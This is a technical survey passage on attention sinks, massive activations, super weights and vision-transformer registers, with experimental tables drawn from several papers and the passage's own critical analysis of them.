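Xiao and colleagues suspected that a model would need only one sink if every training text began with the same token. They trained three models with 160 million parameters each on the same data. One was ordinary, one used softmax-off-by-one, and one was trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text.

| First tokens kept | Ordinary | Softmax-off-by-one | Learned sink token |
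|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.87 | 29,214 | 1,235 |
| 1 | 18.49 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| 2 | 18.05 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| 4 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with the learned token needs only that token, and it does about as well as the ordinary model on standard benchmarks. But it depends far more on its sink, with a perplexity of 1,235 when no first tokens are kept, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model. Training with a dedicated token therefore concentrates the dependence in one known token rather than removing it. A model trained with two such tokens needs both, and its perplexity is 25.73 when only one is kept.

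These experiments show where surplus attention goes and what happens when software removes the tokens that receive it. They provide less evidence about how the first token attracts so much attention. Every later token can see the first one, as Kaul and colleagues also point out, which explains why attention goes to that token but not the mechanism that sends it there.

### Sinks in long-context inference in 2026

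Software developers adopted the method quickly. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Intel added it to its inference software in October 2023, followed by Hugging Face in December and NVIDIA in January 2024. Su and colleagues, who surveyed more than 210 studies of attention sinks, count preserving sink tokens among the basic ways to use them.

In 2026, the method is mostly a baseline for more selective ones. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a window may discard informative tokens from the middle of a text. Methods such as H2O and Scissorhands instead rank tokens by the attention they have received so far, which should keep strong sinks automatically. Newer methods estimate how much losing a token would change the head's output. The arithmetic of the example above still applies to all of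 these methods because they renormalise attention over the remaining tokens, as *MomentKV* (2026) notes. Another group of methods, which *DropKV* (2026) distinguishes from eviction, keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it at each step, which saves time but not necessarily memory.

A sliding window with attention sinks remains a strong baseline. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) compared it with models converted to linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. Most earlier comparisons had used windows without sinks, which fail once the first tokens leave the window. With four sinks in a 64-token window and no training, LLaMA-3.1-70B averaged 78.2% on six benchmarks, against 79.1% for the unmodified model and 75.6% for a version converted with the LoLCATs method.

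Those benchmarks require only a choice between given answers. Tasks in which the model has to write out its reasoning need much larger windows:

| Benchmark and window | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, full attention | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| MMLU, 64 tokens | 70.3 | 60.6 |
| GSM8K, full attention | 75.6 | 50.8 |
| GSM8K, 64 tokens | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 256 tokens | 25.4 | 41.9 |
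| GSM8K, 512 tokens | 41.7 | 49.2 |

The text of a GSM8K problem probably falls outside a 64-token window before the model finishes solving it. Retaining four sink tokens keeps the attention distribution close to normal, but the model still can't attend to the text that has left the window.

Some newer models have a sink that no cache policy can evict. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the learned term in gpt-oss's softmax denominator stays available whatever the window drops, because it is a parameter of each head rather than an entry in the cache. MiniMax tested such a term while designing a sparse attention method, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained the main sink in several heads. Perplexity did not clearly improve, so MiniMax left the term out. Xiaomi did see gains, possibly because most layers of its model used short windows.

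### High-norm patches in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and treats each one as a token. Many models add a class token, whose final vector summarises the image. The class token's attention weights, laid over the image, form an attention map. In DINO, a Meta image model trained without labels, these maps outline the main object clearly enough that other programs can use them to find objects. Its larger successor, DINOv2, performs better on most tasks, but its maps have bright spots in empty parts of the background.

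In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the spots to patches whose final vectors have very large norms (lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches have a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceed 150. These high-norm patches closely resemble their neighbours, so they add little information, and they are more common near the edges of the image. They become distinct around layer 15 of 40 and appear only after a third of training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes examined have them.

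The researchers then trained probes, simple linear models that try to predict some fact from a single patch's vector:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the image (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |
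| ImageNet category of the image (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

High-norm patches hold less information than ordinary patches about their own part of the image and more about the whole. They predict the image's category slightly better than ordinary patches on ImageNet, a large dataset of everyday categories, and far better on the aircraft and car datasets. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model detects redundant patches and uses them to store, process and retrieve global information. They compared these patches to registers, the small memory slots in a processor.

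If so, giving the model separate storage should free the patches. The researchers trained new models with extra learned tokens, called registers, that are included in the input but not used in the final output. The high norms disappeared from the patches and appeared in the registers instead. In a model with one register, a probe identified aircraft from that register with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from high-norm patches. One register was enough to remove the spots, but most experiments used four, which increased computation by less than 2%.

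The clearest benefit was in finding objects without labels. On one set of photographs, the success rate of a method based on DINOv2 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. DeiT-III, a model trained with labels, improved from 11.7% to 27.1%, while OpenCLIP, trained on images with captions, got slightly worse, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Results on other tasks changed little; DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy, for instance, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%.

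### Storage or a no-op

A no-op requires a token's value vector to be close to zero, whereas a head that retrieves stored information needs one that differs from image to image. The probes show that global information is present in a patch but not that later blocks use it, so their results don't distinguish storage from a no-op. The movement of high norms into registers is also consistent with both explanations, since a token without content of its own would suit either purpose.

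OpenCLIP looks more like a case of the no-op. Darcet and colleagues noticed that its high-norm patches stand out in the keys and queries but not in the values, as if the value matrix maps the unusual part of the vector to zero. They judged this by eye and left further study to later work. Their observation agrees with that of Bondarenko and colleagues, who found that background patches that received heavy attention in their vision transformer had smaller values than other patches.

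The storage account also cannot apply to the first token of a language model. That token attends only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever text follows and cannot hold information about that text. Xiao and colleagues regard the two phenomena as analogous, and both do involve heavy attention to uninformative tokens, but only the image model's tokens could store a summary, because each patch can attend to all the others.

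In models that process both images and text, visual sinks seem to matter little for the answers. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in models with full attention, removing a visual sink shifted its share of attention to the text sink rather than to the relevant part of the image, and the answers stayed nearly the same. One would expect this if the heads were disposing of surplus attention and could use either sink.

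### Moving the high norms after training

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the part of the network that produces the high norms. In a version of OpenCLIP, the high norms appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, followed by strong attention to the same patches. In that block, fewer than ten neurons (entries of the block's expanded internal vector) are consistently very active at these patches. DINOv2 has a similar group of fewer than 25 neurons in layer 17.

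To test whether such neurons cause the high norms, the researchers selected the ten neurons in OpenCLIP's early layers with the highest average activity at high-norm patches. They copied each neuron's largest activation to a chosen patch and set the neuron's activation to zero at all others. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch. This did not happen with random neurons, even when the researchers gave them equally large activations, so the selected neurons' output weights to the residual stream must matter. Those weights are unusually large in a few channels, as one would expect if the neurons produce massive activations.

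The same technique can move the high norms out of the image into an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. This "test-time register" requires no retraining. It raised DINOv2's success rate at finding objects from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% for a model trained with registers. Jiang and colleagues also moved high norms onto patches containing misleading text, such as a wrong label stuck on an object. The text then caused errors in 7.5% of cases instead of 50.5%, about the same rate as when they blanked out the pixels. A patch that acquires a high norm evidently loses its local content, as the earlier probes suggested.

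These interventions establish which neurons produce high-norm tokens. They do not explain why training creates such neurons, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that attention layers or position information may also contribute. Another of their experiments says more about what the tokens are for. They first set the ten neurons in OpenCLIP to zero, which removed the high norms. Then they gave each head a constant key and value, the averages for the test-time register over 1,000 images. They measured how often the model chose the right ImageNet category without any training on that task:

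| OpenCLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.3% |
| With a test-time register | 71.3% |
| Neurons set to zero | 55.6% |
| Neurons set to zero, constant key and value added | 71.3% |

The constants restore all the lost accuracy, even though they are the same for every image and so cannot carry information about the one the model is classifying. For this task, then, OpenCLIP needs somewhere to direct attention but does not need to retrieve a stored summary from there.

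The result may not hold for DINOv2, which provided the strongest evidence of storage. Jiang and colleagues did not report the same test on that model, and a probe on its test-time register identified ImageNet categories with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image. Trained registers may also do more than hold a constant. When the researchers merged the four registers of a DINOv2 model into one token, the merged token's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of only 0.83 with the original contribution.

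Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, found that high-norm patches carry mainly texture and background, which would count against the idea that they store global information. But they studied the small DINOv2 model, in which Darcet and colleagues found no true outliers, and took the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) similarly labels the top 2% in each model as outliers, so every model has some by definition. Varma and colleagues' results for trained registers are more informative. Replacing one of the four registers with its average had little effect, but replacing two cut the similarity to the original output by about half, which should not happen if the registers held only constants.

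In OpenCLIP, where constants suffice, the value that Jiang and colleagues added is an average and is not necessarily zero. A head that attends to it may therefore add the same vector to every patch in every image, in which case it would be neither storing information nor performing a no-op.

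## The view that massive activations act as fixed biases

In a neural network, a bias is a number that a layer adds regardless of its input, like the *b* in y = Wx + b. The constant key and value that restored OpenCLIP's accuracy are biases in this sense. Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024 that massive activations also act as biases in language models. Setting four of these activations to zero ruins LLaMA-2-7B's predictions, but setting them to their average over many texts leaves the predictions almost unchanged.

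### Where the values appear

The study covers 25 language models from eight families, ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to models with 70 billion parameters. It defines a massive activation as a value that is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the values appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. The five largest magnitudes in one hidden state were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, of which the first four qualify. A text without a full stop or line break has only two, both at the first token. Other models follow the same pattern with different channels and tokens:

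| Model | Channels | Tokens | Two largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token, first full stop or line break | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 |

Like Kaul and colleagues, Sun and colleagues point out that every later token can attend to the first one. They add that punctuation and words like "of" carry little meaning, so overwriting their vectors loses little information.

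*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports exceptions. Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models have massive activations at words such as "polished" and "cold". Three older Gemma models have them only when the text starts with the special token that marks its beginning, a token the 2024 study left out of its main experiments.

### Zero against the mean

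Over 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean. In LLaMA-2-13B, the standard deviation was 1.1% of the mean. To test whether the models use even these small differences, Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. They measured accuracy as the average over five benchmarks.

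| Massive activations | 7B, perplexity on C4 | 7B, accuracy | 13B, perplexity on C4 | 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.85 | 68.95% | 7.22 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,526 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 7.86 | 68.94% | 7.22 | 71.92% |

If a massive activation encoded something about the text, such as its subject, its value would differ between texts. Replacing it with its average across texts would erase those differences and make predictions worse. Predictions don't get worse, so the later layers need a large value in the right place but not its exact size. *LLM.int8()* tested zeroing outlier channels but not replacing their values with averages.

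Sun and colleagues also set the same number of ordinary values to zero, which had no effect. This control is weak because ordinary values are already close to zero.

Normalisation helps to explain why the exact size hardly matters. If the first token of LLaMA-2-7B has values of 2,622 and 1,547 in two channels and small values in the rest, the root mean square over its 4,096 channels is about 47.6. RMSNorm (with all gains at one) then turns the two large values into 55.1 and 32.5, and an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.004. If the full stop has large values of 802 and 477, they become 55.0 and 32.7. The next attention block therefore receives almost the same vector for both tokens, although the first token's large values were about three times the size. Normalisation would also remove the effect of a 5% increase in both large values.

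The result is less surprising for the first token than for the full stop, because the first token's vector cannot depend on the text that follows. The experiment shows that the value also hardly depends on which word comes first. It does not remove information about where the first full stop occurs, because that position varies between texts and the replacement values stay there.

### GPT-2 with biases of its own

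A constant at one token can affect other tokens only through attention. Sun and colleagues split the attention output in LLaMA-2-7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly identical for every later token and similar across texts. Attention to these tokens therefore adds roughly the same vector everywhere, whereas a true no-op would add a vector close to zero.

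If a model needs such a vector, then supplying it directly should make massive activations unnecessary. The researchers gave each head a learned key k′ and a learned value v′, which work like an extra token that is always available:

extra weight = e^(q · k′ / √d) / (e^(q · k′ / √d) + sum of e^scores)

output = extra weight × v′ + weighted sum of the real values

Here q is the current token's query and d is the number of coordinates in q. "Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three small GPT-2 models, each trained on about two billion tokens: an ordinary one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with these key and value biases. All three predicted text equally well, but only the model with the biases had no massive activations.

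Three other changes failed to remove the massive activations: Miller's softmax, which amounts to fixing k′ and v′ at zero; an extra coordinate in the queries and keys; and a learned constant vector added to the output of attention.

The failure of the third change poses a problem for the idea of a fixed bias, because a constant that is always added is the simplest kind of bias. In the version that worked, v′ is fixed, but how much of it a head adds depends on the query and so can vary from token to token. A model may need that control over the amount as well as the constant itself.

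The failure of Miller's change is also hard to explain under the no-op hypothesis, because the change gives heads an easy way to do nothing. The failure is consistent with the results of Kaul and colleagues, who found that the same change shrank the extreme value at the first token but did not remove it.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on DINOv2, the image model with the strongest evidence of stored information, by replacing all four registers with their averages in every layer. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points across the four model sizes and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. The registers can therefore be constants for image classification. Varma and colleagues found that replacing two registers in the small model changed its output considerably, but much of that output may not matter for classification.

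### Are these the outlier features of 2022?

A massive activation is a single value and an outlier feature dimension is a whole channel, but the two could still occur in the same channels. To check, Sun and colleagues applied the thresholds from *LLM.int8()* to LLaMA-2 and counted a channel only if it met them in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier channels in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which contained massive activations.

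Outlier channels and massive activations can each occur, or matter, without the other. In one masked autoencoder for images, channel 927 was large for every patch, yet the model had no massive activations. Among the models Paglieri and colleagues compared, outliers harmed eight-bit rounding only in OPT-6.7B, but Owen and colleagues could set that model's massive activations to zero with almost no effect on perplexity.

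Later papers often blur the distinction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations as "a small number of hidden channels" with exceptionally large magnitudes, which is closer to the 2022 definition. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) studies only the token that marks the beginning of a text, so the token does not vary in its analysis. This is harmless for the paper's purpose, but it makes a massive activation look like a property of a channel.

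Constancy does not distinguish the two kinds either. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens at once instead of going from left to right. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that its channel 3848 is large at every position, up to five times as large as the next outlier, and compares the channel to a learned constant bias. Removing it makes the model repeat itself endlessly, whereas removing the largest channel in Llama-3.1-8B lowers accuracy only slightly.

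So massive activations are different from the outlier features described in 2022, and in the two LLaMA-2 models they occur in different channels. Other models can have both in the same channel, as Qiu and colleagues describe in Qwen3-235B. Either could have a constant value, but Sun and colleagues demonstrated this only for massive activations.

### The weights behind the values

Massive activations come from a feed-forward block in an early layer, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* identifies one such layer in each of several model families. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the values further, to individual weights. The last matrix of a feed-forward block computes each output channel as a sum:

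output[channel] = sum over internal entries of internal value × weight

If one internal value and the weight it meets are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum. Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. Most of the models they examined have no more than three, and Phi-3-mini has six. In the original LLaMA-7B there is one, and they compared the effect of removing it with that of removing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger:

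| LLaMA-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70.1% | 7.08 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 7.57 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 763.65 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 476.23 |

Removing the super weight shrinks the massive activation by 75%. The super weights of LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B write to channels 2533, 4743 and 2070, respectively, the same channels where Sun and colleagues found massive activations in their 2024 study.

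The last row of the table shows that restoring the activation recovers less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in some other way. The weight multiplies an internal value for every token, not just the one with the massive activation, and Yu and colleagues note that it should influence the same channel throughout the text.

They also found that removing super weights makes common words more likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model ranks "the" highest, at 9.0%. They conclude that super weights suppress such words, but as with BERT's outlier channels, the change may only be a symptom of general damage.

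Oh and colleagues looked one step earlier, at the weights that produce the large internal values. For the beginning-of-text token, they took the five largest internal values in the critical layer and the rows of weights that compute them. In Llama-3-8B these rows hold about 41,000 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. They set either these rows or all the other rows of the same matrices to zero, and averaged perplexity over three text collections:

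| Model | Perplexity, intact | Five rows set to zero | All other rows set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.22 | 122.74 | 20.95 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.43 | 7,707 | 6.89 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.61 | 1,135 | 5.81 |

They infer that pre-training concentrates on these weights. The numbers are equally consistent with a narrower reading, in which this one block does little besides write the massive activation, so most of its other weights are expendable, while the weights in the other layers are all intact. Llama-3-70B's average accuracy fell from 80.1% to 59.4% without the other rows, so even those are not always expendable.

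*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that super weights are critical in two OLMo models, but reports no effect from zeroing weights chosen by size alone in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it. Yu and colleagues, who find super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, had already found that a super weight need not be the largest weight. The null result therefore shows that size is a poor guide to finding super weights, and the two models may still have them.

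### Models that can do without the values

"Fixed but important biases", as the 2024 study calls them, combines two claims. Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing and averaging test on 17 models, this time with the beginning-of-text token, and the results separate the two. These are some of the perplexities on C4:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8.48 | 37 million | 8.48 |
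| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 11.88 | 17,799 | 11.88 |
| Falcon-7B | 21.89 | 154.28 | 21.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.18 | 144.34 | 13.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.33 | 12.84 | 11.33 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 9.84 | 10.84 | 9.85 |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.88 | 12.13 | 11.88 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean is harmless in all seven models, so the claim that the values are constant holds well beyond LLaMA-2. But they are not indispensable in every model, since zeroing them raises perplexity by only 2% in Phi-4 and by less than 1% in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. Model size alone doesn't determine whether they are needed. Zeroing them makes Gemma-3-4B collapse but barely changes Gemma-3-12B.

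Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be damaged by zeroing their massive activations. The damage tends to be worst in models where the activations appear suddenly and then stay level, though Gemma-7B is an exception. The test's design could produce part of this pattern, because it zeroes the activations only once, where they first appear. In Phi-2 and OPT the activations build up over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they grow in several steps, so later blocks may rebuild what the test removed. Zeroing the activations in every layer would show whether these models need them.

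The remedy of explicit biases also fails to carry over. In a GPT-2 model trained on 50 billion tokens, the learned keys and values again shrank the massive activations, but the model did consistently worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The 2024 study had compared only how well the models predicted text. In a LLaMA model with one billion parameters, the biases did not shrink the largest value at all:

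| LLaMA-1B | Largest value | Median | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Key and value biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Biases and weight rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| Tanh function in place of normalisation | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |

In this model, attention went to the extra key only in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the beginning-of-text token. Evidently, a model doesn't always learn to rely on an easily available bias. The two models differ in size, design and training text, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

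Weight rescaling, which keeps the spread of the weights near a target during training, cut the largest activation to a sixth and improved accuracy. So even if a model needs a constant bias, it doesn't have to be as large as 1,416. This agrees with the view that training settings determine how large outliers become.

### How large the values are in current models

Chen and colleagues, who found these large differences in peak size, also checked 24 of the models they surveyed against the 2024 definition, and 20 met it. The table gives the largest value at a representative layer, the median value for the same token, and the ratio between them.

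| Model | Largest value | Median | Ratio | Meets the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | no |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 | 180 | no |

Qwen2.5-1.5B does not meet the definition of massive activations because its ordinary values are large too, although its peak of 7,968 is three times that of LLaMA-2-7B. When rounding uses a single scale, the size of the peak matters more than whether it counts as massive. Owen and colleagues had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32 bits because fp16 cannot represent numbers above about 65,500.

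OpenAI's learned softmax term evidently doesn't keep activations small in gpt-oss-20b, and the earlier GPT-2 experiment with Miller's softmax gave a similar result. Chen and colleagues do not say which token holds the value, so it may not be the first token.

The Qwen3.5 models have gates on their attention outputs and use full softmax attention in only one layer out of four, with linear attention in the others. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, examined this kind of design in models they trained and in 12 public ones with up to 397 billion parameters. Massive activations peak just before each full-attention layer. They mostly fade between these layers when the layers are rare, but persist from one to the next when the layers are common.

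In models trained with a single full-attention layer, the peak in massive activations moved with that layer when it was placed at a different depth. Adding a gate to the layer made the peak much smaller but did not remove it. These results closely link massive activations to softmax attention. They also show that the activations can vary from layer to layer, although they stay constant in LLaMA-2.

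Deleting the four largest values at the input to each full-attention layer lowered average accuracy by 22 to 64%, depending on the model. These hybrids therefore still depend on a few values, although deleting them does not test whether they are constant.

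## Whether massive activations cause attention sinks

Massive activations and attention sinks often occur at the same token, usually the first in the text, and many researchers infer that one produces the other. A survey by Su and colleagues groups such accounts under the name "outlier circuits". *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces a chain in which a few large weights create massive activations, which then cause the model to attend strongly to the tokens that carry them.

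*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun and colleagues at New York University, argues that the standard transformer design makes massive activations and attention sinks likely to occur together, but that either can occur without the other. The paper calls massive activations spikes, and the tokens that carry them spike tokens. A different Sun led the 2024 study that named massive activations.

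The dispute mixes two questions. The first is whether the spikes produce the high attention scores when a trained model processes a text, and the second is why training creates spikes and sinks.

### A chain from weights to attention

An and colleagues count a value as an outlier if it is more than 1,000 times the average of its kind. In LLaMA-2-7B, they found outliers among the activations, the attention totals and the feed-forward weights. On 100 texts of 2,048 tokens, the outlier weights and activations were always in the same channels, and 95% of the positions with an outlier activation were also attention sinks.

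The massive activations start in the feed-forward block of the second layer, where large weights produce extreme internal values. The block's last matrix writes these values mainly into channels 1415 and 2533. In the third layer, the queries and keys of the affected tokens align in coordinates 58 and 122 of each head's 128, which raises the attention scores. The value vectors of these tokens are small. In the last layers, activations of the opposite sign cancel the massive activations, and the sinks also weaken.

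Rotary position encoding may explain why these two coordinates are involved. In the common implementation of LLaMA, it rotates coordinates 58 and 122 as a pair, by only about 28 degrees over 2,048 tokens. A match in those coordinates would therefore depend little on distance, which suits a token that has to attract attention from everywhere in the text.

The 95% overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the share of massive activations that coincide with sinks, so a sink at an ordinary token would not lower it. A cut-off of 1,000 times the average also allows a head at most two sinks in a text of 2,048 tokens, which makes an average of 95% across heads hard to explain unless the overlap test used a lower cut-off.

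An and colleagues also trained five small GPT-2 models on about two billion tokens each:

| Attention | Massive activations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | present |
| Learned constant vector added to the output | present |
| Learned key and value, added on top of ordinary attention | present |
| Learned key and value that compete with the real tokens for attention | absent |
| Output multiplied by a number computed from the input | absent |

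The third and fourth models help explain a result from the 2024 study, in which a learned key and value removed massive activations but a learned constant did not. In both models, the query determines how much of the learned value each head adds. In the fourth, the extra key also takes attention weight from the real tokens. If it takes 90%, their contribution shrinks to a tenth. The fifth model shrinks that contribution without adding anything, and it has no massive activations either. An and colleagues conclude that massive activations help a head scale its output up or down, rather than add a bias.

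The 2024 study's result for Miller's softmax doesn't fit this conclusion well. This softmax also lets a head scale down its output, yet massive activations remained, possibly because its scaling depends only on the scores of the real tokens, so the head has to lower all of them to reduce its output.

The model with explicit scaling was also less affected by rounding. Storing only the weights in eight bits raised its perplexity from 26.95 to 29.22, while the ordinary model's rose from 27.24 to 93.44.

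An and colleagues name softmax as the root cause, for much the same reasons as Bondarenko and colleagues. But they changed attention and observed the effect on activations, so their experiments cannot show whether sinks would survive without the massive activations.

### How a feed-forward block creates the spike

Sun and colleagues count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so LLaMA-2-7B has 64 blocks. They report that block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds the spike to the residual stream, and block 62 cancels it by adding nearly its negative. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels, so the spike hardly changes. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 creates the spike and blocks 70 and 72 remove it.

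The feed-forward blocks in these models multiply two projections of their input. If x is the token's normalised vector, the block computes each internal value *i* as:

internal[i] = SiLU(gate[i] · x) × (up[i] · x)

Here gate[i] and up[i] are rows of learned weights, and SiLU(z) is z × sigmoid(z). For large positive z, SiLU returns nearly z itself (4.97 for an input of 5). Sun and colleagues found on 1,024 sentences that it leaves the projections of spike tokens almost unchanged. For those tokens, the block's output in channel *k* is therefore close to:

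output[k] ≈ sum over i of down[k, i] × (gate[i] · x) × (up[i] · x)

Each term contains x twice, so one can collect all the weights in a matrix U and write the sum as a quadratic form:

output[k] ≈ xᵀ U x, where U = sum over i of down[k, i] × gate[i] up[i]ᵀ

Replacing U with S, the average of U and its transpose, doesn't change xᵀUx, because xᵀUx is a single number and so equals its own transpose. Because S is symmetric, it has a set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors s, each with an eigenvalue λ. The output is the sum of λ × (s · x)² over these eigenvectors.

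In the spike channels, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, so a single direction s determines the output. RMSNorm gives x a length of √d, where d is the number of channels (the gains are part of the weights here). So s · x is √d × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the token's vector and s, and:

output[k] ≈ λ × (s · x)² = λ × d × cos² θ

The paper gives the last step as λ × √d × cos θ, which must be a mistake, since squaring √d × cos θ gives d × cos² θ.

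With 4,096 channels, a vector in a random direction has an average cos² θ of 1/4,096, so the output is about λ. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 produces an output 1,024 times as large. One block can therefore produce ordinary values for most tokens and values about a thousand times larger for a few.

The spike channels share nearly the same direction s, so a token that triggers one triggers them all, and the sizes of their values stay in a fixed ratio set by their eigenvalues. This happens because the channels draw on the same few internal values through unusually large weights of the kind Yu and colleagues call super weights.

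The formula is an approximation that holds only for tokens that point towards s. It gives the same output for a vector pointing the opposite way, but the gate would then receive a large negative number, which SiLU turns into almost zero.

Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models with other kinds of feed-forward block. A model with the older GELU design, which doesn't multiply two projections together, still had a maximum activation of 3,369, compared with 3,818 for the standard design. With a single linear layer as the feed-forward block, the maximum was 688, and with extra attention blocks replacing all the feed-forward blocks, it was 637. In these last two models, the large values built up gradually over several layers. The quadratic amplifier therefore explains why spikes in current models are so sudden and large, but a model can develop smaller spikes without it.

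### How the first token gets singled out

A token's vector can trigger the amplifier only if it points partly in the direction s. Sun and colleagues placed each token of the vocabulary at the start of a text and found that nearly all became spike tokens, from 98.40% in two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in two Qwen3 models. Most exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed during training. The same vocabulary tokens rarely became spike tokens at later positions.

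The first token differs from the others in how attention treats it. It can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always one, and each head simply returns the token's own value vector. If x is again the normalised vector, the whole attention block reduces to:

attention output = x × (sum over heads of W_V × W_O)

The matrix W_V produces a head's values, and W_O projects the head's output back to the residual stream. The sum in brackets is fixed after training, so attention applies the same linear map to the first token of every text. According to Sun and colleagues, this map turns the token's vector towards s. A later token goes through the same matrices, but attention also mixes the values of earlier tokens into its output.

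Full stops and line breaks can behave almost like the first token, which can attend only to itself. Their vectors are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's learned gain vector, so they are unusually large after normalisation. In several early heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself.

It is still unclear what the amplifier responds to. A fixed linear map sends different tokens to different places, and the spike tokens still point in different directions just before the amplifying block. The quadratic form may partly explain how they all trigger the amplifier, because a token does not have to match s closely. A cosine of 0.3 with s already gives an output of about 369λ.

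Rotary position encoding cannot mark the first token directly. It changes only queries and keys, and the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is one whatever its query and key are. The first token must therefore be distinguished by the absence of other tokens' values in its attention output. A direct test is to stop a later token from attending to earlier ones in the first layers and check whether that token becomes a sink. Informal tests on Qwen3-8B suggest that it does, but they have not revealed a specific channel that identifies the token before the spike appears.

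### From a spike to a nearly constant key

Normalisation removes most of the differences between tokens that have a spike, such as the first token and the full stop in LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows this for made-up vectors with 4,096 channels and all gains set to one, and includes a vector without a spike in the last row. The first vector has a root mean square of about 17.5 before normalisation.

| Before normalisation | After normalisation |
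|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 and the rest 1 | 57.1, 28.6 and the rest 0.06 |
| 300, 150 and the rest 1 | 56.2, 28.1 and the rest 0.19 |
| All 1 | All 1 |

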